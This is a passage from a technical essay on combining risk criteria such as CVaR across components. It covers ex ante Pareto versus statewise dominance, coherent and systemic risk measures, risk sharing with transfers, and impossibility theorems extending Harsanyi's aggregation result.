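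| 3% | 0.74 | 160 | 160 |
| 4% (always together) | 1 | 160 | 160 |

The average total loss is 8 in every row, so correlation makes no difference under expected value. Under CVaR, correlation can change which option ranks higher. Suppose the alternative is a sure loss of 60 on each component, or 120 in total. The sure losses rank higher in every row if we add the components' CVaR scores, but only when q is above 1% if we apply CVaR to the total loss.

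Ex ante Pareto rules out any such sensitivity to correlation because each component scores the rows equally, as in the coin-toss proof of Harsanyi's theorem. Any component scores them equally if its score depends only on the distribution of its own outcomes. A designer who thinks two failures at once are worse than two separate ones must therefore give up ex ante Pareto or add a component that measures joint failure.

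### When the two sums agree

The textbook condition for agreement is that the outcomes are comonotone, meaning they are all increasing functions of one underlying variable, so one never gets worse while another gets better. *A tale of two allocations* (2026) restates the classical result that the CVaRs of comonotone losses add up to the CVaR of their total.

For CVaR, a weaker condition is enough. At q = 3% the two sums already agree, although each loss still occurs 1% of the time without the other. Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR), prove that the sums agree if and only if a single event of probability α contains the worst cases of every component. At q = 3%, that event is the occurrence of at least one loss, which has a probability of exactly 5%. In their stock market example, the six worst days out of 252 in 2009 were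 the same for the S&P 500, the NASDAQ and the Dow Jones, so combining the three in a portfolio would not have reduced CVaR at that level.

*Partial comonotonicity and distortion riskmetrics* (2025) gives a more general rule for rank-dependent criteria when utility equals payoff. These criteria weight outcomes by a curve over their ranks. Within any range of ranks where the curve is straight, the components can order the cases differently and the total's score will still equal the sum of their scores. The curve for expected value is straight throughout, so the components can order all the cases differently. CVaR's curve bends once, at α, so the only requirement is that the same cases make up the worst α for every component.

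Wang and Zitikis also show that the sum of the CVaRs is the largest CVaR the total can have, given each component's distribution. Adding the scores therefore scores the total under the most pessimistic assumption about how the losses depend on each other. This is reasonable if the designer doesn't know how they are related, but that reasoning doesn't apply to X and Y, because the designer knows that their bad results never coincide.

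Knowing that the correlation is low may not help much either, because correlation summarises all the cases while CVaR depends only on the worst ones. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) proves that, far enough into the tail, capping a measure of dependence does not bring the worst possible score of the total below the comonotone case. For example, each of the two losses has a CVaR of 100 over the worst 1% of cases, and the CVaR of their total reaches the full 200 once q is 1%, where the correlation is only 0.22.

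### Coherent risk measures and value at risk

Subadditivity is one of the four properties that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed for any sensible measure of risk. For losses, they are:

- Monotonicity: if one loss is at least as large as another in every state, its score is at least as high.
- Cash invariance: adding a sure loss of c raises the score by c.
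- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number.
- Subadditivity: the score of a total is at most the sum of the separate scores.

CVaR satisfies all four, but value at risk (VaR), an older risk measure used in banking, does not. The 5% VaR is the smallest level that the loss exceeds in no more than 5% of cases. Each of the two losses occurs in 4% of cases, so each has a VaR of 0. If they are independent, at least one occurs in 7.84% of cases, and the VaR of the total is 100. This violates subadditivity because the VaR of the total is greater than the sum of the separate VaRs.

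VaR also responds to correlation in the wrong direction here. If the losses always coincide, the total is positive in only 4% of cases and its VaR falls back to 0, although a loss of 200 is much more likely. Wang and Zitikis report that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced VaR over the worst 1% of cases with CVaR over the worst 2.5% as its standard measure of market risk, to capture tail risk better.

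Coherence does not determine which sum to use. *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (Almen and Dentcheva, 2025) extends the axioms to systems with several units, replacing subadditivity with convexity, which is equivalent given positive homogeneity. It constructs one measure that combines the units' outcomes in each state before assessing risk, and another that scores each unit before combining the scores. Both satisfy the extended axioms if their components are coherent. Almen and Dentcheva prefer to score first when units hold confidential information or when the risk has to be shared fairly among them. Scoring first protects privacy because each unit can report one number without revealing its distribution, but this does not show that the resulting ranking is better.

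### The axiom behind each order

Research on systemic risk, the risk that a whole system such as a banking network collapses, has an axiom that does settle the choice. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013) describe an economy as a table of losses, with a row for each firm and a column for each state. A systemic risk measure assigns a number to the whole table. Besides monotonicity, positive homogeneity and convexity, they require "preference consistency", which is statewise dominance extended to cover ties. They compare two columns of losses by applying the measure to economies in which those losses are certain. If economy A's column is at least as bad as economy B's in every state, then A must be at least as risky as B.

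Chen and colleagues prove that any such measure first aggregates the firms' losses in each state and then applies an ordinary risk measure to the results:

ρ(X) = ρ₀(Λ(X₁), …, Λ(Xₘ))

where Xₖ is the column of losses in state k, Λ is the aggregation function and ρ₀ is the risk measure. The central step is short.

1. Define Λ(x) as the risk of an economy in which the losses x are certain.
2. Suppose two economies have the same value of Λ in every state. Each is then at least as bad as the other in every state, so preference consistency makes them equally risky.
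3. The risk of an economy therefore depends only on its list of aggregate losses, one for each state. The function that turns this list into a number is ρ₀.

The other axioms only determine the shapes of Λ and ρ₀. The decomposition still holds when Chen and colleagues drop either convexity or positive homogeneity, and *Risk-Consistent Conditional Systemic Risk Measures* (2016) obtains it in a more general setting without convexity. *Geometrically convex return risk measures on AM-algebras* (2026) adapts it to a different family of risk measures and examines what happens when some of the conditions fail.

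Adding the scores cannot satisfy preference consistency under CVaR. When losses are certain, the rule adds them, so by step 2 it would have to treat any two economies with the same total loss in every state as equally risky. The two losses of 100 that never coincide score 80 each, for a sum of 160. If one component bears both, it loses 100 in 8% of cases and scores 100, while the other scores 0. The total loss in every state is unchanged, but the sum of the scores falls from 160 to 100.

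A parallel argument leads from ex ante Pareto to adding the scores. A component with a CVaR of 80 ranks its lottery equally with a sure loss of 80. If we replace every component's lottery with its equivalent sure loss, the tie version of ex ante Pareto requires the overall objective to rank the new option equally with the original. So if the overall objective ranks sure losses by their total, it ranks the original lotteries by the sum of their scores.

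Statewise dominance and ex ante Pareto can start from the same ranking of sure outcomes. Statewise dominance extends that ranking to uncertain outcomes one state at a time, while ex ante Pareto extends it one component at a time.

### Capital before or after aggregation

The aggregation function can be something other than the plain total. Chen and colleagues criticise the total because it lets one firm's profits cancel another firm's losses, although a regulator typically cannot make one firm pay for another. One of their alternatives counts only the losses. If one firm loses 100 and another gains 100, the total is 0, but this function gives 100. In another of their examples, the losses are reductions in the capacity of individual links in a network, and Λ is the smallest reduction in the overall flow that accommodates them. A designer can therefore keep statewise dominance without letting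 a gain on one component offset a loss on another.

*Meyer risk measures* (2025) still calls aggregating first "the conventional way" to construct systemic risk measures. Others have questioned it because of what the score is for. Regulators often read a risk score as the amount of capital that would make the system acceptable, and the conventional form adds this capital after aggregating. *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets* (2015) also allows a regulator to allocate it to individual institutions beforehand. For fixed allocations, *Dual representations for systemic risk measures based on acceptance sets* (2019) defines the risk as

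ρ(X) = the smallest m₁ + … + m_d for which S(X + m) is acceptable

where X lists the institutions' financial positions, m lists the capital each receives, and S aggregates the results in each state.

If S is the plain total, the timing makes no difference, because the total of X + m is the total of X plus the total capital. The timing matters if losses spread. If a bank's loss of 100 would cause its creditors to lose another 50, covering the aggregate loss afterwards takes 150, but giving the bank 100 beforehand prevents the creditors' losses.

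Even when capital is allocated first, S combines the outcomes in each state before anyone judges whether the system is acceptable, so the result can differ from adding the scores. If "acceptable" means that every institution passes its own test, each needs capital equal to its own score, and the least total is the sum of the scores.

In *On Fairness of Systemic Risk Measures* (2018), the regulator also fixes the total capital today but lets each institution's share depend on which state occurs. Suppose two institutions can each lose 100, but never in the same state. Fully covering both takes 200 if their shares are fixed in advance, but only 100 if the money goes to whichever one fails. The lack of overlap can therefore reduce the capital needed, but only because money can move between the institutions.

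### When sure transfers justify the sum

The same ability to move money provides a separate reason to add the scores. Suppose the divisions of a firm have to share a random total loss. They can divide it in any way that adds up to the total in every state, and each division scores its own share. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no other allocation improves one division's score without worsening another's.

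*Quantile-based Risk Sharing* (Embrechts, Liu and Wang, 2017) states that, for finite scores that satisfy monotonicity and cash invariance, an allocation is Pareto efficient exactly when it minimises the sum of the scores. For rewards, where higher scores are better, an efficient allocation maximises the sum.

One half of the proof is immediate. If some other allocation improved one division's score and worsened none, it would have a lower sum, so an allocation with the lowest sum must be efficient. For the other half, suppose n divisions have scores s₁, …, sₙ, and another allocation has scores s′₁, …, s′ₙ whose sum is lower by d. Move to the other allocation and have each division i also take on the sure loss

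tᵢ = sᵢ − s′ᵢ − d/n.

A negative tᵢ means division i receives money. The payments add up to d − d = 0, so the divisions are only paying one another and the total loss stays the same. By cash invariance, division i now scores s′ᵢ + tᵢ = sᵢ − d/n. Every division is better off than under the original allocation, so that allocation was not efficient.

At first, each division bears one of the two losses that never coincide, and each scores 80. If division A takes both losses, its score rises to 100 and division B's falls to 0. The total drops from 160 to 100, but A is worse off, so B pays A a sure 50 and both end up with a score of 50. The drop in the total looked like a fault when the overall objective should not have depended on who bore the loss. Here it measures a gain that the divisions can share.

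Free reallocation also removes the conflict between the two sums. Embrechts and colleagues calculate the lowest sum the divisions can reach. If all the divisions use CVaR at the same α, this sum equals the CVaR of the total, which is 100 in this example. If they use different levels, it equals the CVaR of the total at the largest α, and the divisions can reach it by giving the whole loss to the least cautious one. Similarly, if the components of option X could split its total of 1 equally in each state, each would get a sure 0.5 and prefer X to the 0.4 that Y gives it.

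The result depends on transfers being available. *Counter-monotonic Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) notes that an efficient allocation may not have the best sum if every share must be a loss, or every share a gain. For example, suppose A's score is its average loss in the worst 5% of cases, B's is its average loss in the worst 10%, and A bears the entire 8% chance of losing 100. Their scores are 100 and 0. If B bore the risk instead, the scores would be 0 and 80, which is a lower sum. With transfers, A could pay B a sure 90 to take the risk, and the scores would be 90 and −10, which is better for both. But that payment would give B a gain in most states. If gains are forbidden, any share of the loss that B accepts makes its score worse, so the original allocation is efficient despite its higher sum.

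Even with transfers, the theorem does not establish whether the scores are good measures of risk. It covers VaR because VaR is cash-invariant. If A and B each bear one of the losses that never coincide, both have a 5% VaR of 0, and this allocation is efficient even though the firm loses 100 in 8% of cases. Embrechts and colleagues conclude that an economy whose regulators rely on VaR needs some regulation against risk sharing.

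Objectives such as speed and safety fail the earlier requirement that value be transferable between objectives. Suppose a delivery firm can choose between two routes. One scores 10 for speed and 1 for safety, and the other scores 4 and 6. Neither is better on both objectives, so both are Pareto efficient, but their sums are 11 and 10. If the scores were money, the firm could take the first route and transfer 5.5 from speed to safety. The result, 4.5 and 6.5, would beat the second route on both objectives. Speed can't be transferred to safety, however, and the proof has no other way to show that the second route is inefficient.

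Without a common unit, the scales are also arbitrary, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The firm can use weights to express how much safety it would accept in exchange for speed, but the weights don't make the exchange possible. The risk-sharing argument does apply to two depots that both measure their results in money, if the firm can move money between them.

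## Can a better formula than the sum avoid the conflict?

Adding the scores violates statewise dominance, and scoring the total violates ex ante Pareto. Both rules use a sum, but several theorems show that no other formula satisfies both principles either, given some further assumptions. This rules out products, minimums and more elaborate formulas. Without those assumptions, some formulas do satisfy both principles.

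### An exchange that both components prefer

The earlier reservoir plan gives water supply 10 in a wet year and 4 in a dry year, and gives flood protection 2 in a wet year and 9 in a dry year. The two years are equally likely. A revised plan moves one unit from supply to protection in the wet year and one unit from protection to supply in the dry year.

| | Wet year | Dry year | Average | Worst case | CVaR, α = 0.9 |
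|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply, original plan | 10 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6.67 |
| Supply, revised plan | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6.78 |
| Protection, original plan | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 2 | 5.11 |
| Protection, revised plan | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 3 | 5.22 |

Each component loses one unit in its better year and gains one in its worse year, so its worst case and CVaR both rise. The yearly totals stay at 12 and 13.

If we lower supply by 0.05 in both years of the revised plan, each component's worst case and CVaR are still higher than under the original plan, so ex ante Pareto requires the overall objective to rank the revised plan higher. But the yearly totals fall to 11.95 and 12.95. If the overall objective ranks outcomes that are certain by their total, statewise dominance requires it to rank the original plan higher.

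This contradiction arises whatever formula the overall objective applies to uncertain plans. Expected-value components avoid it because the exchange leaves both averages unchanged and the reduction then lowers one of them.

A designer can still avoid the conflict by using a formula other than a weighted sum to rank outcomes that are certain. Suppose each year's value is the lower of its two results. The original plan is then worth 2 in the wet year and 4 in the dry year, while the revised plan is worth 3 and 4.95, so both principles favour the revised plan. An impossibility theorem therefore needs a justification for ranking such outcomes by a weighted sum.

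### Known odds and unknown states

That reason comes from the theorems, which use a framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. The framework has two kinds of chance. First a state occurs, and nobody needs to know its probability. Then a device with known odds, such as a coin or a die, selects the outcome. An option assigns a lottery to each state, and mixing two options means mixing their lotteries within each state. A constant option assigns the same lottery to every state, so uncertainty about the state does not affect it.

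In this framework, multiple-prior components follow expected utility when they compare constant options, and depart from it only when the result depends on the state. If the overall objective also follows expected utility on constant options, Harsanyi's theorem implies that it ranks them by a weighted sum of the components' utilities. Outcomes that are certain are constant options, so the overall objective must rank them by the same sum.

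This rules out the minimum. A fair coin toss between the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives each component an expected utility of 0.5. If the overall objective is the lower of the two expected utilities, it ranks the toss above either outcome and so violates independence, as the product of the scores did. If it is instead the expected value of the lower result after the toss, the toss is worth 0 and ranks below a certain (0.4, 0.4), although the toss gives both components a higher expected utility.

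### Measuring attitudes to uncertainty

Let f and g be two constant options and E an event, such as a wet year. One bet gives f if E occurs and g if it does not, and the opposite bet gives g if E occurs and f if it does not. For an expected-utility component, the values of the two bets add up to the values of f and g, whatever the probability of E, because one bet gives f exactly when the other gives g. Gajdos and colleagues measure departures from this with a coefficient k:

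V(f if E, g if not) + V(g if E, f if not) − V(f) − V(g) = k |V(f) − V(g)|

where V is the component's score. A negative k means that the component is averse to uncertainty about E, a positive k means that it seeks such uncertainty, and k = 0 means that it is neutral.

Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2005), in *On the impossibility of preference aggregation under uncertainty*, an earlier version of the same work, give a formula for k that covers most of the criteria discussed here:

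k = ρ(E) + ρ(not E) − 1

Here ρ is the weight the criterion gives to an event when that event brings the better result. For a multiple-prior preference, ρ is the event's lowest probability in the set. In the earlier example with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, k = 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. The two opposite bets score 4 each, for a total of 8, while a sure 10 and a sure 0 total 10. The shortfall of 2 is 0.2 times the difference between 10 and 0.

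CVaR's multiple-prior form makes its k easy to find. Let p(s) be the forecast probability of state s and x(s) the payoff there. CVaR is the lowest value of

Σ q(s)x(s)

over all probability distributions q with q(s) ≤ p(s)/α in every state. To make this expectation as low as possible, put as much probability on the worst state as the limit allows, then on the next worst, and stop when the total reaches 1. Every limit is 1/α times the forecast probability, so the total reaches 1 once q has covered the worst fraction α of cases, and the result is the average over that fraction. For the earlier lottery that pays 0, 5 or 10, at α = 0.2, q puts 0.5 on each of the two lower payoffs, which gives the same 2.5 as before.

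Now let p be the forecast probability of E. The states outside E can receive at most (1 − p)/α in total, so the lowest probability of E is 1 − (1 − p)/α, or 0 if that number is negative. Doing the same for "not E" and adding gives

k = −min(p, 1 − p, α, 1 − α)/α.

Therefore, k is negative whenever α is below 1 and the event's forecast probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The table compares several criteria for an event with a forecast probability of 0.5.

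| Criterion | Score of a bet that pays 1 if E occurs | Score of the opposite bet | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 0.444 | 0.444 | −0.111 |
| Multiple-prior, probability from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Rank-dependent, square-root curve | 0.293 | 0.293 | −0.414 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5, or worst case | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Best case | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Why two components cannot both count

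Gajdos and colleagues prove their theorem for rankings they call rank-dependent additive. In such a ranking, a bet's value is the sum of two terms, one for E and one for "not E", and the terms depend on which of the bet's two results ranks higher. The theorem has four assumptions.

- Every component's ranking and the overall ranking are complete, transitive and continuous.
- Each ranking has a set of well-behaved options, and mixing any two options in the set gives another. Mixing the same member of the set into two bets never changes their order, and bets between members satisfy the weak sure-thing principle. For multiple-prior preferences, the constant options form such a set.
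- The components are diverse. For each component, there are two options that it ranks differently and all the others rank equally. These options must belong to the well-behaved sets of all the components and of the overall objective.
- If every component strictly prefers one option to another, so does the overall objective.

The overall value of a bet is therefore a weighted sum of the components' values plus a constant, with no negative weights. If two components have positive weights, both must have k = 0 for the event. A component that is not neutral to uncertainty either has a weight of 0 or determines the ranking by itself.

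The proof calculates the overall objective's k in two ways. Suppose there are two components with weights of ½ each.

1. Mixing with constant options does the work here that mixing in general did in Harsanyi's proof. It forces the overall value to be V₀ = ½V₁ + ½V₂ plus a constant.
2. Compare the certain outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 0), which differ only for component 1. By the definition of k, the two bets between them change the overall total by k₀ × ½. Calculated from the components, the change is ½ × k₁. So k₀ = k₁, and the same argument with (0, 1) gives k₀ = k₂.
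3. Now compare (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the overall objective ranks equally. The definition of k multiplies k₀ by a difference of 0, so the two bets between these outcomes change nothing. Calculated from the components, the change is ½k₁ + ½k₂, which by step 2 is k₀. So k₀ = 0, and both components are neutral.

Step 2 also prevents a cautious component from cancelling out a bold one. A worst-case component with k = −1 and a best-case component with k = 1 would satisfy step 3 on their own, but step 2 requires both to match the overall k.

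If the weights are unequal, say 0.7 and 0.3, the overall objective no longer ranks (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally. Step 3 can then replace (1, 0) with a lottery with known odds that gives (1, 0) with probability 3/7 and (0, 0) otherwise. This lottery is worth 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3, the same as (0, 1).

In the earlier worst-case example with weights λ and 1 − λ, both components have k = −1, so the theorem again implies that one of the weights must be 0.

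The theorem proves, rather than assumes, that the overall objective and its components must be neutral. In *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin had already found this pattern for rank-dependent preferences. As Gajdos and colleagues quote them, "the EU-like conditions are to be found here in the conclusion", whereas Harsanyi put expected utility in his premises.

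### Components by states

In a grid with a row for each component and a column for each state, ex ante Pareto compares options row by row, while statewise dominance compares them column by column. This is why the two are so hard to combine.

| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Water supply | a | b |
| Flood protection | c | d |

Under ex ante Pareto, extended to ties, each row affects the overall ranking only through that component's score. Under statewise dominance, also extended to ties, each column affects it only through the overall value of that year's result. A formula that satisfies both must therefore make two calculations agree:

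W(I₁(a, b), I₂(c, d)) = I₀(w(a, c), w(b, d))

On the left side, I₁ and I₂ score the components, and W combines the scores. On the right side, w assigns a value to each year's result, and I₀ accounts for uncertainty about the year. For example, the left side could add the scores, and the right side could score the total. A better formula requires functions that make this equation true.

Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, solves the equation with a theorem of János Aczél and Gyula Maksa. If the functions are continuous and strictly increasing, the overall ranking must come from a sum with one term for each cell:

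φ₁(a) + φ₂(b) + φ₃(c) + φ₄(d)

When the functions are also smooth, we can use exchange rates to see why. For small changes, the exchange rate between two cells is the number of units in one that make up for losing one unit in the other.

1. The rate between a and b is the water supply component's own rate, so it depends only on a and b. In the same way, the rate between c and d depends only on c and d.
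2. The rate between a and c depends only on a and c, because such an exchange affects the wet year alone. The rate between b and d depends only on b and d.
3. The cells b and c share neither a row nor a column, but it is possible to exchange b for a and then a for c. The resulting rate does not depend on d. It is also possible to go through d, and that rate does not depend on a. Both routes must give the same rate, so it depends only on b and c. The same reasoning applies to a and d.

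Every exchange rate therefore depends only on the two cells it involves. With four cells, that can happen only if the ranking comes from a sum of separate terms.

So far, each component could still have a different utility function in each state, but known odds rule this out. Suppose Harsanyi's theorem, applied to constant options, gives supply a weight of 0.7 and protection a weight of 0.3. A unit of supply in the wet year then exchanges for 7/3 units of protection in the wet year. Protection's rate between the two years converts these into protection in the dry year, each unit of which exchanges for 3/7 of a unit of supply in the dry year. The factors 7/3 and 3/7 cancel, so supply's rate between the two years must equal protection's.

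But supply's rate can depend only on a and b, and protection's only on c and d. Two quantities that depend on different variables and are always equal must both be constant. If the rate is 1.5 dry-year units for one wet-year unit, both components value an option as though the wet year had a probability of 0.6. So both components follow expected utility with the same probabilities.

Zuber's theorem establishes this for any finite number of states and components. It assumes that every component and the overall objective have complete, transitive and continuous rankings that satisfy independence on constant options and strict statewise dominance. Strict statewise dominance means that an option must rank higher than another if its result is better in one state and no worse in any other. The theorem also assumes that the components are diverse, meaning that for each component there is a pair of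 constant options that it ranks unequally and all the others rank equally. The overall objective must also satisfy Strong Pareto.

Under these assumptions, all the components and the overall objective must follow expected utility with the same probabilities, and the overall utility must be a weighted sum with positive weights. The theorem thus includes the earlier result that expected-utility components with different probabilities cannot be combined.

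In a 2015 paper on ranking multidimensional alternatives, Mongin and Pivato independently reached the same conclusion. According to Zuber, their framework is more general and also covers problems without uncertainty. Instead of lotteries with known odds, they assume roughly that the set of alternatives has no gaps, even with some entries held fixed, and that one can move continuously between any two equally ranked alternatives without changing their rank. Zuber credits Blackorby and colleagues with the idea behind both proofs, that Pareto separates the grid by rows and dominance separates it by columns.

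The grid argument can reach common probabilities without known odds because the overall objective ranks results the same way whether the year is wet or dry. The wet-year terms φ₁ + φ₃ and the dry-year terms φ₂ + φ₄ must therefore rank pairs the same way. This is possible only if one sum is a rescaled copy of the other, with the same factor for both components. That factor is the ratio of the two years' probabilities.

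### Which criteria the theorems cover

Zuber describes his class of preferences as wider than that of Gajdos and colleagues. It includes criteria that theirs leaves out, but it requires strict dominance, which excludes some criteria that theirs covers. Each criterion in the table applies to uncertainty about the state and takes expected utility over known odds.

| Criterion | Theorem of Gajdos and colleagues | Theorem of Zuber |
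|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Covered | Excluded |
| CVaR, α below 1 | Covered | Covered only if every state has a probability above 1 − α |
| Multiple-prior | Covered where an event's lowest and highest probabilities differ | Covered only if every distribution in the set gives every state a positive probability |
| Rank-dependent | Covered where k is not 0 | Covered if the curve never goes flat |
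| Entropic | Not covered, but a separate example shows the conflict | Covered |

Strict dominance excludes the worst-case criterion because raising the payoff in the best state leaves the worst case unchanged. It also excludes CVaR at α = 0.2, which ignores the best 80% of cases. But with two equally likely states and α = 0.9, CVaR gives each state a weight of at least 0.444, so it satisfies strict dominance and Zuber's theorem applies to it.

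The entropic component in the last row of the table averages payoffs over coin tosses and applies the entropic formula only to the state. One that treated coin tosses and states alike would follow expected utility, and both theorems would permit it.

Gajdos and colleagues give an example for a family of such criteria, in which a component applies a curved function to its expected utility in each state before averaging across states. Simplified to equal weights, the example compares option X, which gives (1, 0) in one state and (0, 1) in the other, with a certain (0.5, 0.5). Both options have the same total in each state, so the overall objective ranks them equally. But each component strictly prefers a sure 0.5 to an even chance of 1 or 0, so ex ante Pareto requires the overall objective to rank the certain outcome higher. Gajdos and colleagues conjectured that a more general theorem would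 cover these criteria, and Zuber's theorem does.

### How much depends on each assumption

Giving every component the same risk criterion does not avoid the conflict, which arose in the reservoir example even though both components used the same forecast and the same α. Expected-utility components can be combined if they share their probabilities, but Gajdos and colleagues prove that multiple-prior components cannot, even if they share their set of distributions. This is because the worst distribution in the shared set can differ between components, as it does for X and Y.

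This also defeats a proposal by Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, who restricted the Pareto principle to choices on which everyone has the same beliefs. Their restriction resolves the disagreement between expected-utility components with different probabilities, but the components here already have the same beliefs, so it excludes no choices.

The assumption of diversity matters more. Components can be combined if they all rank constant options alike and differ only in their attitudes to uncertainty. A designer might, for instance, give half the weight to a project's average profit and half to the CVaR of the same profit. Both components depend on the same profit in each state, so raising it in every state raises both scores, and no exchange between components is possible. Zuber thinks it restrictive to assume that people have identical attitudes to known risks, but the assumption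 is natural for a system that monitors a single quantity. It does not fit a system that monitors two different quantities, such as supply and protection or speed and safety.

A partial failure of diversity does not remove the conflict. Suppose a third component is the sum of supply and protection. Then no two outcomes can differ in the third component alone, so the diversity condition fails as stated. But Zuber notes that the impossibility remains if the condition holds for only some of the components. The weights are then no longer unique.

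The grid proof needs strictness because its chain of exchanges fails if an exchange rate is 0. For a worst-case component, a unit in the better year has no value, so no amount of it makes up for a loss in the worse year. Zuber says he adopts the strict condition for simplicity, to rule out states that never affect a ranking. The worst-case criterion has no such states, since any state can affect its ranking by becoming the worst.

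Still, the exclusion is narrow. A component that gives 99% of the weight to its worst case and 1% to its average satisfies strict dominance, so Zuber's theorem covers it. The theorem of Gajdos and colleagues covers even the pure worst case, since it requires only the weak sure-thing principle and the weak form of Pareto.

The assumption about known odds is the most doubtful one for CVaR, because designers who use CVaR usually apply it to every source of randomness, including weather, sensor noise and the system's own coin tosses. Such a component violates independence even on constant options, as lotteries A and B showed, so neither of the theorems that use lotteries applies to it. Only the argument from exchanging wet and dry years remains, and it needs no lotteries but does require the overall objective to use a weighted sum to rank outcomes that are certain.

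When the odds are unknown and each component is judged by its worst case, the minimum is a real alternative to the sum. Gajdos and colleagues (2005) point out that if outcomes are not lotteries, the overall objective can take the lowest of the components' worst cases. Finding each component's worst state first gives the same result as finding each state's worst-off component first, because both lead to the lowest number in the grid. That number is 0 for X and 0.4 for Y, so Y is better overall. Y is also better in each state by the same standard, so the two principles agree.

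This works only because every calculation is a minimum. At α = 0.9, each component's CVaR for X is 0.444, so both components prefer X to the sure 0.4 of Y. But in both states, the lower of the two results is 0 under X and 0.4 under Y, so statewise dominance favours Y, which again conflicts with the components' shared preference for X.

A better ranking of outcomes that are certain would not help at α = 0.9 either. The grid argument requires each component's score to rank options the same way as a sum with one term per state. The exchange rate between the two years must then be a number that depends only on a, divided by a number that depends only on b, so changing b from 4 to 12 must change the rate by the same factor whether a is 10 or 2.

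CVaR does not behave like this. It weights the better year 0.444 and the worse one 0.556, so a unit in the wet year is worth 0.8 dry-year units if the wet year is better and 1.25 if it is worse. With a = 10, raising b from 4 to 12 raises this value from 0.8 to 1.25. With a = 2, the wet year is worse in both cases, so the value stays at 1.25. For two equally likely states, CVaR equals the worst case at any α up to 0.5, so the minimum avoids the conflict in that range. For α between 0.5 and 1, no continuous formula that strictly increases with every component's score can avoid it.

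## Which versions of Harsanyi's theorem hold without expected utility?

Ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance are compatible for a few criteria. Blackorby and colleagues find that if everyone agrees on the probabilities, ex ante Pareto and a state-by-state counterpart can both hold for some versions of three theories that depart from expected utility: prospect theory, subjectively weighted utility, and anticipated utility (an early name for rank-dependent preferences). The overall objective is then a weighted sum of the components' utilities, possibly after applying an increasing function to each.

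### Criteria that ignore rank

The grid of components and states shows that each component must rank options in the same way as a sum with one term per state. Prospect theory in its original form meets this condition, because it multiplies each outcome's utility by a decision weight instead of a probability. Suppose a dry year has a probability of 0.1 but a decision weight of 0.2, and a wet year has a probability of 0.9 but a weight of 0.8. The original reservoir plan then scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 for supply and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4 for protection, or 12.2 together. Weighting the yearly totals of 12 and 13 also gives 12.2. If the only uncertainty is whether the year is dry or wet, the components behave as if they followed expected utility with a dry-year probability of 0.2. They depart from it only when the probabilities change, because doubling a probability need not double its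 weight.

For a rank-dependent component with curve f, a state of probability p has weight f(p) if it is the worse of two states and 1 − f(1 − p) if it is the better. The two weights are equal only if

f(p) + f(1 − p) = 1.

A curve with f(0.1) = 0.2 and f(0.9) = 0.8 passes this test and gives the same weights as the reservoir calculation. The square-root curve fails because it gives a state with probability 0.5 a weight of either 0.707 or 0.293, depending on how its outcome ranks. CVaR also fails for every α below 1. With three or more states, the curve must also satisfy f(p + q) = f(p) + f(q), and only a straight line does so for every set of probabilities. The criteria that pass can therefore give a particular state more weight than its probability, but they cannot give an outcome extra weight because it is bad.

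### Dominance in place of expected utility

Another way to derive a sum is to require only that the overall objective respect comparisons that hold under nearly any attitude to risk. One lottery stochastically dominates another if its chance of ending at or below each level is no higher than the other's, and is lower for at least one level. For example, an even chance of 9 or 1 dominates an even chance of 7 or 1.

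Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, assume expected utility neither for the components nor for the overall objective. Their setting has at least three components and a fixed number m of equally likely states. They require the overall objective to satisfy these conditions:

- It can compare any two outcomes that are certain, and its ranking of them is continuous.
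- It satisfies statewise dominance, including the version for ties.
- If each component's lottery under one option either dominates its lottery under another or is the same, the overall objective ranks the first option at least as high. If there is dominance for at least one component, it ranks the first option higher.
- For any outcome and any one component, there is an equally good outcome in which all the other components are at 0.

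The overall objective must then rank options by

(1/m) Σₛ Σᵢ φᵢ(xᵢ(s))

where xᵢ(s) is component i's outcome in state s and each φᵢ is a continuous, increasing function. This is an expected sum of transformed outcomes. (A second theorem, in which the set of individuals can vary, does without the last condition.)

The central step shows that the ranking of some components' outcomes cannot depend on the others. Suppose a delivery firm rates its routes for speed, safety and savings. When savings are 2, it ranks speed 8 and safety 3 above speed 4 and safety 6, but when savings are 9, it ranks them the other way round. Here are three options with two equally likely states, with outcomes in the order speed, safety, savings:

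| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | (8, 3, 2) | (8, 3, 9) |
| Slow when savings are low | (4, 6, 2) | (8, 3, 9) |
| Slow when savings are high | (8, 3, 2) | (4, 6, 9) |

By statewise dominance, "always fast" is better than "slow when savings are low" and worse than "slow when savings are high". So "slow when savings are high" must be better than "slow when savings are low". But each component has the same lottery under those two options. Speed, for instance, has an even chance of 8 or 4 under both. The overall objective must therefore rank them equally, which is a contradiction.

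The theorem yields a sum because it does not require the overall ranking to follow the components' own risk criteria. Gustafsson and colleagues note that the ranking need only respect the part of a component's preferences that agrees with stochastic dominance. In the earlier example with options X and Y, suppose there is a third component that neither option affects. X gives each of the first two components an even chance of 1 or 0, and Y gives each a sure 0.4. Neither lottery dominates the other, so the conditions do not determine the choice. If φ leaves outcomes unchanged, X scores higher, 1 to 0.8. If φ is the square root, Y scores higher, 1.26 to 1. A designer can therefore make the overall objective cautious by choosing the curves φᵢ, but cannot make it follow each component's CVaR.

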